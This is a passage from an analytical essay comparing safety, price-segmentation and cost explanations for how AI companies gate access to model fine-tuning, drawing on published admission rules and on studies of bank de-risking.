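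Whether the lottery is worth it depends on h, the harm done in each case. The lottery prevents about $200 of harm for each harmless customer it turns away, and fine-tuning would be worth more than that to many businesses. The identity check prevents about $2,000 of harm per harmless customer lost. But if each case did $5 billion of harm, as a model that helped someone start an epidemic might, the lottery would prevent about $200,000 of harm per customer lost. The safety argument for tight restrictions is therefore strong for models that could contribute to such disasters, but weak for a small model that sorts invoices.

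The formula also treats all malicious customers alike, so it overstates how much gates reduce harm. The most skilled attackers are likely to do the most damage and to be the best at getting past both the gate and the later checks. A gate that keeps out careless attackers may halve the number of malicious customers but reduce harm by much less than half.

### Why a safety measure can also make money

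Those who defend the tiers on safety grounds can accept that they are profitable. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, attribute the gated release of leading models to commercial concerns and worries about misuse, and observe that keeping a model behind an online interface helps with both. Similarly, banks profit from the customers they vet. Expected harm is not calculated from revenue or motive, so a profitable gate can reduce it as much as an unprofitable one.

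Requiring verification can let a company sell more. Wybitul points out that if companies demand it only for requests they would otherwise refuse, legitimate users lose nothing and gain a way to have those requests fulfilled. Wybitul also expects the business case for verification to grow as models become more useful to specialists and more dangerous if misused.

The membership of OpenAI's cyber programme is as ambiguous as the list of firms with early access to Mythos. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 organisations that had signed up, most of them very large and eight of them banks or investment firms. OpenAI also gave smaller security teams API credits from a $10 million fund. In *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI says it gives priority to firms whose defensive work can protect thousands or millions of other people. That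 is a reasonable argument about benefits, but it doesn't show that those firms are less likely to misuse the models.

The safety case for requiring a payment history is weaker. A customer who had met OpenAI's threshold for GPT-4o mini ($250 spent and a 14-day wait) had usually given the company a payment method in somebody's name and some record of how the account behaved. This is a rough substitute for the review of past queries that Google DeepMind proposes. The rule also slows down people who return after a ban, since someone who wanted 100 new accounts would have to spend $25,000 and wait two weeks.

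These advantages are modest. The $250 buys usage that a malicious customer may want anyway, criminals can use stolen cards, and it is easy to behave well for two weeks. An identity check gives better information for under $2. Payment history mostly adds a track record, and a company could require 14 days of clean use without a minimum spend. The defence also assumes that customers who have paid more behave better, which is an empirical question. Google DeepMind and Wybitul don't propose spending as a criterion, and the nearest thing in OpenAI's framework is the undefined phrase "trusted customer relationships".

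### Limits that the proponents admit

OpenAI tells applicants to its cyber programme that it does not expect the identity and purpose requirements to prevent all misuse. Google DeepMind calls access control in AI "relatively nascent" and acknowledges that restricting a whole model to a small group also blocks its harmless uses.

Wybitul accepts that linking people's real identities to their requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and logging tools that protect users' privacy. Requiring certificates could also exclude legitimate researchers in countries that don't issue them. Wybitul proposes that companies work with regional authorities and approve these researchers by hand in the meantime. Approving people by hand would help individual researchers, but it would again rely on staff judgment, which verification was partly meant to replace. OpenAI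 says it wants "clear, objective criteria" for its cyber programme and should not decide centrally who gets to defend themselves.

Restricting access to fine-tuning can also hinder safety research. Bucknall and Trager interviewed AI researchers and found that some had dropped projects because they couldn't get enough access to suitable models. Fine-tuning was among the forms of access most needed for research on alignment and robustness. Keeping these researchers out may reduce the risk from malicious customers but make it more likely that flaws go unnoticed. Bucknall and Trager suggest giving more sensitive access to more trusted researchers, with a board independent of the company's own research deciding each case. They concede that setting fair criteria for each tier raises "many difficult normative questions".

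There is also little evidence about how well trust-based access works. OpenAI's framework lists several possible tests for refusals, including expert attacks and public rewards for finding ways round them, but only one for trust-based access, which is to widen access gradually and watch for abuse. In its safety framework, the chip maker Nvidia promises to restrict "at-will fine tuning" of frontier models in its customisation tool unless safeguards are in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Nvidia's framework a score of zero for proof that its containment measures, which include access controls, would be sufficient.

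### What the safety view predicts

A gate that exists to lower misuse risk should differ from a sales tool in ways that outsiders can sometimes observe.

1. Restrictions should follow danger. OpenAI's principle for its cyber programme is that more powerful or permissive capabilities require stronger vetting. A company applying it to fine-tuning would guard a model with strong biology or hacking skills and leave a weaker one open, even if customers wanted the weaker one more.
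2. Information should open the gate. A small firm that proves its identity, explains a harmless project and accepts monitoring should get in, and a large firm that refuses to do so should stay out, however much it offers to spend.
3. The customer's field should matter. A law firm sorting contracts should face fewer questions than a virology laboratory of the same size.
4. Heavier use should bring more scrutiny. Nvidia's framework includes KYC checks for users with high output needs, and Egan and Heim would reserve their scheme for customers above a threshold of computing power. On the segmentation view, the biggest customers should get the easiest treatment.
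5. Admitted customers should remain under supervision, and the company should expel those who break the rules even when they are profitable.
6. Gates should move with evidence about safety. They should tighten when someone finds a new attack and loosen when the checks have passed tests. A staged opening that never widens, or widens only when sales are slow, would count against this view.
7. A gate should loosen when the same dangerous capability is freely available elsewhere, because turning customers away then prevents little harm. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the other developer. A rival that vets its own customers just as carefully should make no difference, although on the segmentation view it would.
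8. The same model should have equally strict gates wherever it is on sale. If customers can avoid a company's checks by buying through a cloud partner, the checks do little to keep out anyone determined.

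## The case that the tiers reflect cost, capacity and product fit

A company might use tiers to ration fine-tuning even if it had no wish to charge large customers more and no worry about misuse. Hosting a customer's own version of a model uses computing power that could serve other customers, and a good fine-tuning project takes staff time. Many customers would also do nearly as well with a cheaper model.

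### What it costs to host a customer's model

A company can serve thousands of customers at once with one copy of an ordinary model's weights. It loads the copy onto a group of GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models, and processes many customers' requests together, so the chips are rarely idle. If fine-tuning for one customer changes all the weights, the company has to load a separate copy for that customer alone. Suppose the chips for one copy cost $20 an hour. Keeping it loaded for a month then costs about $14,400, however little the customer uses it, and a customer who spends $500 a month covers only a small part of that. The company can unload the model when nobody is using it, but then the next request has to wait while it loads again.

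Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this cost. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), and the tuned model uses W + BA in place of W. Together, A and B hold 65,536 weights, 1/256 as many as W. Many customers can then share one copy of the base model, and the company adds a customer's small matrices when that customer sends a request.

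In mid-2023 OpenAI was not yet using LoRA for fine-tuning, according to The Decoder's *Great news for Nvidia*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly said that a shortage of GPUs was limiting both the fine-tuning API and access to private models, which were for customers with budgets over $100,000. The shortage also delayed a version of GPT-4 that could read longer prompts, a feature that has little to do with misuse. These remarks are second-hand. Fortune (2023) traced them to a blog post by Raza Habib, who ran the AI company Humanloop, about a closed meeting of some 20 people. The post was later taken down at OpenAI's request. If Habib's account is accurate, some customers had to wait for chips even with six-figure budgets.

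A company short of chips could raise its price until demand fell to match supply. That wouldn't be price discrimination, because the higher price would reflect a real cost, since chips that serve one customer can't serve another. But it would leave mostly large customers, so an outsider could easily mistake it for segmentation.

### GPT-4 fine-tuning

OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023 and announced experimental access for GPT-4 that November. In *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023), OpenAI warned that developers would have to work harder to get meaningful gains from fine-tuning GPT-4 than they had to get substantial gains with GPT-3.5. It promised to let developers who were actively fine-tuning GPT-3.5 apply for access as "quality and safety" improved. OpenAI therefore gave safety as a reason for going slowly, but it also admitted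 that the product did not yet work very well.

According to a developer, OpenAI's support staff said the company took requests only from organisations that had fine-tuned other models because fine-tuned GPT-3.5 would be enough for most organisations.

The prices make this plausible. Suppose a customer has 500 examples of 1,000 tokens each and trains on them four times over, which makes two million training tokens. It then sends the model ten million tokens a month and gets two million back. At the prices OpenAI published, it would have paid:

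| Model | Training | Monthly use |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo | $16 | $42 |
| Ordinary GPT-4 | None | $420 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4 | $180 | $630 |

Fine-tuned GPT-4 cost 15 times as much to use as fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and 50% more than ordinary GPT-4. OpenAI also expected improvements from fine-tuning GPT-4 to be hard to get, so a customer new to fine-tuning would usually have been wise to start with the cheaper model.

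The rule about past jobs also makes sense for an unfinished product. Organisations that had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 already had training data, and they could tell whether GPT-3.5 fell short. One developer had run 15 to 20 jobs, some only as experiments, before the option to request GPT-4 appeared. Developers with that experience can give useful feedback on a model that fine-tuning improves only a little.

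Product fit explains low demand for GPT-4 fine-tuning better than it explains why OpenAI refused customers who wanted it. If the price covers the cost, a customer who expects too much loses only its own money. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid complaints and requests for help from disappointed customers, but requiring them to fine-tune GPT-3.5 first was a crude way to do that. One developer with a budget asked whether there was any way to petition for access, because they wanted to train a model on images and GPT-3.5 was useless for that. Admission wouldn't have helped, since the programme covered only text. But the rule would also have kept out a developer whose text task was too hard for GPT-3.5, unless they first paid for GPT-3.5 jobs they had no use for.

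The way the programme ended supports the cost explanation. When OpenAI opened GPT-4o fine-tuning to all paying developers in August 2024, it recommended the new model over GPT-4 because it was more than ten times cheaper to run and three times cheaper to train. A company trying to protect a premium feature would have had more reason to restrict fine-tuning of GPT-4o, since it was the better product.

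### Custom models

OpenAI also offered some organisations a much larger service, the Custom Models programme. Its researchers would change every step of GPT-4's training for a customer, who would have exclusive use of the resulting model. OpenAI called the programme "very limited (and expensive)" in its announcement but did not give a price.

OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) describes two projects. Harvey, which makes an AI tool for lawyers, had tried prompting, document retrieval and ordinary fine-tuning before OpenAI trained a model on the equivalent of ten billion tokens of case law and other legal material. At the list price for GPT-4 fine-tuning, a single pass through that much data would cost $900,000, before counting researchers' time. Lawyers preferred the custom model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. SK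 Telecom, a South Korean phone company with more than 30 million subscribers, used a lighter service called assisted fine-tuning. Over several weeks, OpenAI and SK Telecom raised the quality of the model's conversation summaries by 35%.

OpenAI chose these examples to advertise the programme, and it did not report how many projects had disappointing results. Even so, cost and product fit explain this gate better than they explain any other. Each project took weeks of work by people with rare skills, and a customer with a few thousand examples would have gained little that ordinary fine-tuning couldn't provide. The requirement for billions of tokens of data favours large or specialised businesses, but it applies to the project rather than the size of the account.

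The claim that most customers gain little should not be extended beyond GPT-4. In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that "most organizations can see meaningful results quickly" with self-serve fine-tuning, and reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI had reason to be optimistic because it was selling the service, and it began closing self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026. But if it believed what it wrote in 2024, poor results can't have been its reason for restricting fine-tuning in general.

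### Why careful vetting favours big spenders

A company with a sincere safety motive might also end up with a spending threshold, because much of the cost of vetting is the same for every applicant. Suppose staff must check who owns a business, what its project is for and whether the training data match that purpose before the business can fine-tune the company's strongest model. If each review costs $3,000 and the company keeps 30% of a customer's spending after it pays for computing power, the customer must spend $10,000 before the company recovers the cost of the review.

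| Customer's yearly spending | Company's margin | Left after a $3,000 review |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $600 | −$2,400 |
| $10,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| $200,000 | $60,000 | $57,000 |

The company loses money in the first year on anyone who spends less than $10,000. If it requires a review and won't review customers at a loss, it will turn all of them away. The customer spending $2,000 may be the safest of the three, but the company won't find out, because the review costs more than it would earn from that customer in the first year. Critics would be right that spending decides who gets in, even though the company admits only customers it has vetted.

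More generally, the lowest yearly spending at which a review pays for itself is

F / (g × a × T)

where F is the cost of a review, g is the margin, a is the share of applicants who pass and T is the number of years a review lasts. If half of applicants fail, the company has to pay for two reviews for each customer it gains, and the threshold doubles to $20,000. If everyone passes and a review lasts three years, it falls to about $3,300. Riskier fields need more thorough reviews, so a small virology company would face a higher threshold than a small law firm.

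This defence works only if the company carries out an expensive review. At a 30% margin, an identity check at under $2, the price Wybitul gives, would justify a threshold of less than $7. The $250 that OpenAI required for GPT-4o mini would leave $75 for vetting at the same margin, but OpenAI moved accounts up automatically, so it had no review to pay for. Vetting costs better explain gates where staff judge each customer, such as Microsoft's invitations for GPT-5.

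Even there, the company could let small customers pay for their own reviews. A start-up with a valuable project might pay $3,000, and one that refused would be choosing to go without access. A company that cites vetting costs but won't accept payment for vetting needs another reason to restrict access.

### What happened when banks had to vet customers

Banks, which must vet their customers by law, have faced the same problem for longer. In the 2010s many closed or refused accounts, citing the risk of money laundering and terrorist financing. Regulators use the term "de-risking" for dropping broad categories of customer instead of managing the risk each customer poses. Those affected included money-transfer firms, pawnbrokers and charities working in difficult countries. Some small money-transfer firms thought the banks were using money laundering as an excuse for commercial decisions.

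In July 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned a study of what banks were doing and why. For *Drivers & Impacts of Derisking*, Artingstall, Dove and colleagues (2016) spoke to 24 banks individually, gathered data indirectly from 15 more and heard from another 20 to 25 at round tables. They also interviewed charities, trade associations and businesses that had lost accounts. Banks took part voluntarily, and the numbers were too small for statistical analysis, so the study is better evidence of how banks reasoned than of how common that reasoning was.

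Artingstall and colleagues found that banks often dropped small firms while keeping larger ones in the same sector. Some banks required a minimum revenue from customers in risky sectors to offset the cost of checking them, much as in the example above. Others treated size as a sign that a customer had good controls. Banks may also have expected regulators to blame a large regulated customer rather than its bank if something went wrong. One bank would serve only two money-transfer companies, and told the others to join those companies' networks or go without its services.

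Artingstall and colleagues thought that rising compliance costs, stricter capital rules and thinner margins on deposits explained many closures of active accounts. But most banks had never calculated these costs for each customer, and the decisions seem to have rested on "a gut feel of costs and profitability". Staff shortages mattered too. One large bank felt it didn't have enough compliance staff to monitor all its customers, so it accepted less risk across the board. A small new bank planned to take only as many high-risk customers as its compliance team could handle.

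Risk also mattered independently of cost. Banks closed some profitable accounts because they believed no amount of checking would make the risk of a large fine or a scandal acceptable, for instance where they couldn't see whose money was passing through.

The study's figures suggest that the $3,000 in the example is realistic only for demanding cases. One bank spent about £2,300 to £3,300 vetting each foreign bank that wanted an account with it, and an outside investigator's report cost £7,000 to £20,000. Another bank spent about £40 on checks and £2 on automated screening for each new corporate customer, and another £160 on a detailed assessment of the roughly 1% who raised concerns. That averages about £44 per customer, or slightly more with the handful of cases that went to senior staff. These figures leave out branch and sales staff time and at least a quarter of other compliance costs,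 but even if the cost were double, a 30% margin would put the threshold at around £300 a year. An AI company that sorted its applicants this way would have trouble justifying a $10,000 minimum for all of them.

Banks also refused to let risky customers pay for their own checks, even though those customers often offered. Some bankers thought the payments would look almost like a bribe, or that higher fees would reveal a customer's risk rating and help criminals game the system. Others feared the FCA would object to the unequal treatment. Artingstall and colleagues considered this too cautious and called it a market failure, though they accepted that criminals would be happy to pay as well. An AI company might hesitate to sell reviews for similar reasons, so its refusal isn't proof of bad faith.

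De-risking affected few accounts overall. One bank closed 2,500 charity accounts in 2014, and only 59 of those closures might have been related to compliance. The FCA accepted that banks could make commercial decisions but told them not to use money-laundering rules "as an excuse" for closures made for other reasons.

Later official reviews, in the United States and Europe, also found that cost and risk were hard to separate:

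- In 2018 GAO, the US Government Accountability Office, estimated from a survey that 80% of banks near the south-western border had closed accounts over money-laundering risk. The same share had limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because those customers attracted more attention from regulators. The margin of error was 11 percentage points. The national sample, according to CUNA's *MSBs and financial inclusion*, was 406 institutions, 115 of them in the border region.
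- In January 2022 the European Banking Authority listed among the causes of de-risking cases where "the real or expected cost of compliance exceeds profits", alongside cases where the risk was more than a bank would accept or its staff lacked the expertise to judge it.
- The US Treasury consulted more than three dozen banks, regulators, non-profits and others before publishing a strategy in April 2023. Rosenberg (2023), in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking*, named profitability as the main factor but added that the cost of compliance itself affects profitability. For firms sending money to high-risk countries, the strategy found that this cost "often outweighs the revenue generated by these accounts", as quoted in Vixio's *High AML/CFT compliance costs and risks are most important causes of de-risking*.

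Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023) criticised the Treasury's conclusion as close to circular, because regulation creates the costs that make these customers unprofitable. Similarly, if an AI company turns away a small firm because a safety review would cost too much, the safety rule and the cost are both necessary causes, and the question of which was the real one may have no answer.

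The FCA returned to the subject after a public row over whether banks were closing accounts because of customers' political views. It asked 34 firms how many accounts they had refused, suspended or closed over three half-year periods, and why, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Farage-inspired de-banking review reveals zero accounts closed solely due to political beliefs* (2023). The most common reasons were that an account was dormant or that the firm had concerns about financial crime. The regulator then read samples of case files for its *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024). In cases filed under general financial-crime concerns, it found worries about the cost of the extra checks as well as about crime. Some firms had filed many of their decisions under "other", and several changed their stated reasons after rechecking the files.

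When a company says it refused a customer because of risk, it may partly mean that the customer was too expensive to check, and its own records may not separate the two reasons. The FCA struggled to sort out the reasons of the firms it regulates even though it could demand their files, and nobody has comparable power over the companies that sell fine-tuning.

The comparison with banking has limits, since the law requires banks to vet customers and regulators fine them heavily for failures. An AI company vets its fine-tuning customers largely by choice and can decide how thorough to be, so it has less excuse than a bank for adopting a review so expensive that small customers can never pass it.

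### What the cost view predicts

If companies are mainly rationing chips and staff time, outsiders should be able to observe some of the following.

1. Gates should loosen when fine-tuning gets cheaper to provide, whether through more chips, more efficient methods or a smaller model. This should happen without any new safety results and without pressure from a rival.
2. Danger should make little difference. A company should restrict a harmless model that is expensive to host more tightly than a cheap one with worrying skills.
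3. Shortages should affect other products too. A company that limits fine-tuning for lack of chips should also be capping ordinary traffic or delaying unrelated features, as OpenAI reportedly was in 2023.
4. Preparation should count for more than size. A small firm with clean data and a way to measure results should get in ahead of a large one with a vague plan.
5. Customers who cover the full cost should be welcome. A company should admit those who pay for reserved hardware or for their own review, and the price should be close to what these cost.
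6. Spending thresholds should match the cost of a real review. They should fall when the company automates its checks, and there should be none where nobody reviews the customer.
7. A cloud partner with spare capacity should offer the same model on easier terms, whereas on the safety view the terms should be equally strict.
8. When too few customers benefit, the company should drop fine-tuning for everyone, including its largest accounts. Keeping it for them alone would fit this view only if their projects covered the cost of the service.

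## What the published admission rules ask for

A company that wants to lower misuse risk has to learn something relevant to misuse about each customer. Its published admission rules are the easiest place to check whether it tries to do this.

An admission rule could ask for a customer's identity, intended use, safeguards (such as product filters or limits on which staff can use the model), payment history or account status. Account status is how the company classifies the customer, such as whether the customer has an account manager, pays by monthly invoice or has run fine-tuning jobs before. Identity, intended use and safeguards bear fairly directly on misuse, while payment history and account status mostly reflect how much business the customer has done with the company.

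| Gate | Published criterion | Date | Information collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI usage tiers, old thresholds | $5 to $1,000 paid | 2025 | Payment history |
| OpenAI usage tiers, new thresholds | $5, $100 or $500 of credit bought | December 2026 | Payment history |
| OpenAI, RFT of o4-mini | Verified organisation | May 2025 | Identity |
| OpenAI, any new fine-tuning job | Use of a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days | July 2026 | Account status |
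| Microsoft, most fine-tuning | Azure subscription, project and owner role | May 2026 | None beyond an account |
| Microsoft, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Current customers of these models | February 2026 | Account status |
| Microsoft, RFT of GPT-5 | Invitation through the account team | May 2026 | Account status, perhaps more |
| Microsoft, guardrails or abuse monitoring off | Account-managed or in an eligible programme, plus a form | July 2025 | Account status, intended use, work email |
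| Amazon Nova Forge | $100,000 a year and approval by the Nova team | December 2025 | Payment, perhaps more |
| Amazon, adjusted content moderation | Approved business use case | October 2025 | Intended use |
| Google, Gemini tuning | Cloud project and a dataset | July 2026 | None beyond an account |
| Google, "block none" filter setting | Account team's allowlist or invoiced billing | July 2026 (still restricted) | Account status |
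| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | Bought through Amazon's cloud | November 2025 | Left to Amazon |

None of these published rules requires customers to describe their own safeguards. Only two require customers to state an intended use, and both are for customers who want weaker guardrails. OpenAI asked about intended use on its form for GPT-4 fine-tuning, but that programme has ended.

Companies ask about purpose when a customer wants the guardrails loosened, but mostly don't when it wants to fine-tune. They have a good reason. While the guardrails are on, the company can screen the training data, test the finished model and monitor how the customer uses it. Once it agrees to switch them off, it loses some of those checks and has to rely on what it knows about the customer. But the checks on fine-tuning are incomplete, as Google DeepMind concedes, so asking about purpose would be useful there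 too.

### Rules based on payment

OpenAI's usage tiers are the clearest example of a rule based on money. Willison's *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* listed the thresholds in 2025 as $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000. A user in the forum thread *What is tier system in one ai* quoted the rule for the top tier as $1,000 paid and at least 30 days since the first successful payment.

OpenAI has since reduced the paid tiers to three. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, an organisation reaches the Build tier by buying $5 of credit, Launch by buying $100 and Grow by buying $500, and upgrades are automatic. The published table no longer includes a waiting period. OpenAI still listed the same three tiers on 5 December 2026.

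The wait was the only condition a customer could not meet with money alone. It was also the more defensible half of the rule, since it gave OpenAI a short track record to review. Under the current rule, a new organisation could move from the lowest paid tier to the highest by buying another $495 of credit, which would raise its monthly usage limit from $500 to $200,000.

OpenAI gives misuse as one reason for limiting traffic, but its example is a malicious customer who floods the API with requests to overload it. Its other reasons are fairness between customers and the load on its own machines. None of these reasons, as described, applies to a customer who quietly trains a model to write malware. OpenAI advises developers who build on its API to consider offering bulk processing only to "trusted customers" and manually reviewing users who exceed a limit, but its own tiers involve no such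 review, although it monitors use in other ways.

Usage tiers matter less for fine-tuning than they did in 2024, because reaching one is no longer enough to get access. OpenAI now warns that "meeting a usage-tier threshold doesn't grant access to every model". It tells developers who can't see a model to check their data-retention settings and any model-specific requirements. A retention requirement would fit the safety view quite well, since OpenAI can't review traffic it doesn't store.

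Whether a customer can start a fine-tuning job now depends on its own record. Under the schedule in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, an organisation that had never fine-tuned a model could buy $500 of credit in December 2026, reach the top tier and still be unable to start a job. This counts against the prediction that customers can buy access, at least at the published prices. Money may still help developers who want to keep using a retired model. OpenAI tells them that they may, in some cases, be able to pay for dedicated capacity, and refers them to its sales team.

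Amazon's Nova Forge costs far more than the top usage tier but requires hardly any more information. According to AWS's user guide, *Amazon Nova Forge*, the customer attaches a "forge-subscription" label to its own account role, makes sure the role has the right permissions, and requests a subscription. None of these steps requires the customer to disclose what it intends to build. The Nova team then decides whether to approve the request, using criteria that are not in the guide.

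The price has become harder to check, because AWS now tells customers to look up the fee in the Nova Forge console. According to SiliconANGLE, the first customers included Sony, Booking.com and Cosine, one of OpenAI's trusted partners for GPT-4o fine-tuning. A young company with investors' money can pay such a fee as readily as a conglomerate can, but a university group with neither investors nor a conglomerate's revenue cannot.

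The fee would work as a safety measure only by keeping the number of customers small, but Amazon now lets anyone train a strong model without paying the fee. On 1 December 2026, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, a software engineering model, with open weights. On coding tasks that Amazon had kept out of training, Ergo succeeded 65.4% of the time, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5.5 and 85.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone can download and fine-tune Ergo, for good or bad purposes, without approval.

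Nova Forge customers pay for better raw material. AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs* was still advertising the service on 5 December 2026. Nova Forge is the clearest example of versioning in the table, but it is a poor example for critics who object to the language of trust, because Amazon sells it as a premium service and doesn't present the fee as a safety measure.

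### The identity check for o4-mini

When OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini in May 2025, it asked applicants for proof of identity, a requirement they couldn't meet by spending more. OpenAI approved one safety researcher immediately, so the process was almost certainly automated, with nobody at OpenAI considering what the researcher wanted to do. The researcher was unsure whether OpenAI also required a minimum usage tier, which they could have reached by spending $1,000.

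The check partly fits the safety view because OpenAI applied it to the stronger model. In the same announcement, OpenAI opened supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 nano, its cheapest model, without mentioning such a check.

The identity check may also have been meant to guard against rivals distilling the model. The developer who objected to showing government ID also wanted access to reasoning summaries, the condensed accounts of how a model reached its answer, so the check seems to have covered those too. Reasoning summaries are useful for distillation, but it is less clear how a terrorist would use them. An identity check can help trace both kinds of customer, and the published rule doesn't show which one concerned OpenAI more.

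OpenAI also offered a 50% discount to customers who shared their datasets. The datasets gave OpenAI more information about what those customers were doing, but sharing was optional and the stated aim was to improve future models.

A customer who disliked the check could go to Microsoft for the same model. Microsoft lists reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini as generally available, with no identity condition. For ordinary fine-tuning, it requires a project, an owner role within that project, and an Azure subscription, which is free to open. The customer's own administrators assign the role, so it controls which employees can deploy a tuned model but gives Microsoft no information about the business.

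In April 2026, Microsoft extended o4-mini training to more than a dozen regions at lower prices. Three weeks later, OpenAI closed its own fine-tuning platform to newcomers. The admission rules for o4-mini were not equally strict on the two platforms, as they should have been if the rules were a safety measure. Someone who did not want to give OpenAI a photograph could train the model on Azure.

The identity check still has some value because some malicious customers are careless. Microsoft also screens training data and tests finished models, as OpenAI does, and may learn a good deal about subscribers from billing. But because OpenAI's largest partner didn't copy the check, it can have had only a modest effect on who got to train o4-mini. The check also has little left to protect, since OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and all its fine-tuned versions to shut down on 23 October 2026.

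### What most customers meet

Most of the published rules are looser than the dispute might suggest. Unless it says otherwise, Microsoft makes the models it sells available to all Azure customers for any use its terms permit, with no registration form. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* begins with preparing a dataset. According to *About supervised fine-tuning for Gemini models*, a copy of Google's documentation, every project could run at least one tuning job at a time by default and had to request extra quota to run more. This rule concerns capacity and applies equally to a bank and a student.

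In late 2025 Google's open access to fine-tuning included even Gemini 2.5 Pro, its strongest model in the Future of Life Institute's comparison. This fits poorly with both the view that strong models always need vetted customers and the view that companies always reserve fine-tuning of their best models for large buyers.

Anthropic limited fine-tuning to the older Claude 3 Haiku and required customers to go through Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, according to the Future of Life Institute. Tessl, a software company, wrote in 2026 that enterprise customers could still fine-tune Claude through Bedrock, but this was a passing remark on a vendor's blog and is weak evidence. Amazon's other fine-tuning service, SageMaker AI, lets customers compare a model they have trained with Claude or GPT, but they can fine-tune only models with open weights, according to AWS's *Model customization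 on Amazon SageMaker AI*. For those models, Amazon promises that there are "no quotas to negotiate".

Anthropic thus restricts which models can be fine-tuned much more than who can fine-tune them. No published rule lets any buyer, large or small, fine-tune one of the newer Claude models. If private deals don't differ from the public terms, this is hard to call price discrimination. The restriction is consistent with concern about misuse, concern about copying, or a lack of interest in the product.

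### Gates where staff decide

Microsoft's invitation-only rule for GPT-5 is the strictest in the table and also the vaguest. Microsoft tells interested customers to contact their account team. Customers without an account team can't easily get one. In a July 2025 set of answers about restricted services, Microsoft said it was unable to accept requests to become a managed customer.

The purpose of the invitation is unclear. It may be meant to prevent misuse, since GPT-5 is a much stronger model than o4-mini. It may also be meant to protect customers from huge bills, but Microsoft already automatically pauses any reinforcement fine-tuning job that reaches $5,000 and lets the customer decide whether to continue. The invitation might instead protect Microsoft's hardware, or let the company test an expensive product on customers it knows.

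If the gate is a safety measure, the model's age is a little puzzling. Microsoft announced the gated release on 30 May 2026. Twelve days later, OpenAI told developers that it would remove the same version of GPT-5 from its own API on 11 December and recommended GPT-5.6 instead. Customers can now train Ergo, which did better on Amazon's coding tasks than GPT-5.5, a later model than GPT-5. A company worried mainly about misuse should relax the gate on an ageing model once people can get similar abilities without going through a gate. Ergo had been out for only a few days by 5 December, so it is too early to fault Microsoft for keeping its gate.

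Account history can also determine access to models that don't seem to raise safety concerns. In February 2026, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) announced in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that current customers could continue training these two 2024 models. Hundreds of customers had been using tuned versions. Microsoft probably wanted to keep existing business without attracting more of it to old models. Safety is an unlikely reason for excluding new customers from GPT-4o, since they could train o4-mini.

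Google used a list of approved customers to decide who could tune at least some of its newer models. In the forum thread *Allowlist request*, a customer wrote that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite worked in their project, but they saw only the 2.5 series among the models they could tune. They asked to join the list, gave their project's name and region, said that billing was active, and described their product, a tool for conducting live interviews. In another thread, *Request*, the founder of a personality-classification start-up began by mentioning their membership of Google's start-up programme and a tuning run they had already finished on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

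These two applicants were guessing at what would count, and they guessed commercial standing, technical readiness and a sensible project. Others didn't know how to apply. One customer asked how to join a preview they had seen in Google's documentation, and another complained that nobody from Google had answered. By June 2026 Google's list of tunable models included Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), from the news aggregator StreamingMeme. That summary is brief, and its headline adds a Pro model missing from its list, so it isn't enough to establish who had access.

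Published rules are a poor guide to admission when staff decide who gets access, because staff can ask for more than the rules require. The rules are nearly complete for automatic systems such as OpenAI's usage tiers, where no employee has a chance to ask for anything else. With GPT-4 fine-tuning, only developers who opened OpenAI's form learned that it asked about their intended application. Microsoft's account teams might question GPT-5 customers closely about biology or hacking, and the Nova team might check every subscriber against a sanctions list.

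A company might also have a good reason to keep its criteria private. If Microsoft published the answers it wanted, dishonest applicants could prepare them. Some bankers in the FCA's study had a similar fear of revealing how they rated customers. But when the criteria are secret, honest applicants can't tell what they need to prove, and the company can't use them as evidence that it cares about safety. To learn more, outsiders would have to collect the forms or ask rejected customers what staff had asked them.

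### Where account status buys weaker guardrails

Commercial standing and safety conflict most directly in the rules on guardrails. A customer with the right account status can ask the company to remove protections that others must keep. At Google, a customer could get some of those protections removed just by changing how it paid.

Microsoft lets every customer adjust how severe a prompt or answer must be before the guardrails act on it. Customers need approval to turn the guardrails partly or fully off or to modify abuse monitoring, and only those with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can get it. The published rule does not distinguish between a model as Microsoft sells it and one the customer has fine-tuned.

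Microsoft does ask such customers about purpose. Under its July 2025 rules, Microsoft made applicants choose an intended use from a list on the form and held them to it. It rejected forms sent from personal email addresses, warned that customers might have to verify their details again, and took five to ten business days or more to process each application. This is the closest match in the table to what the safety view recommends.

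Microsoft also seems to choose what to restrict by how dangerous it is. The same policy covered custom synthetic voices, speaker recognition and software that identifies people from their faces, all of which have obvious uses in fraud or surveillance. Features of those services that were not on the restricted list stayed open to everyone without registration. Microsoft says the criteria for turning off abuse monitoring may be stricter for some advanced models. A wish to reward large accounts would not by itself explain making the most capable models harder to unlock.

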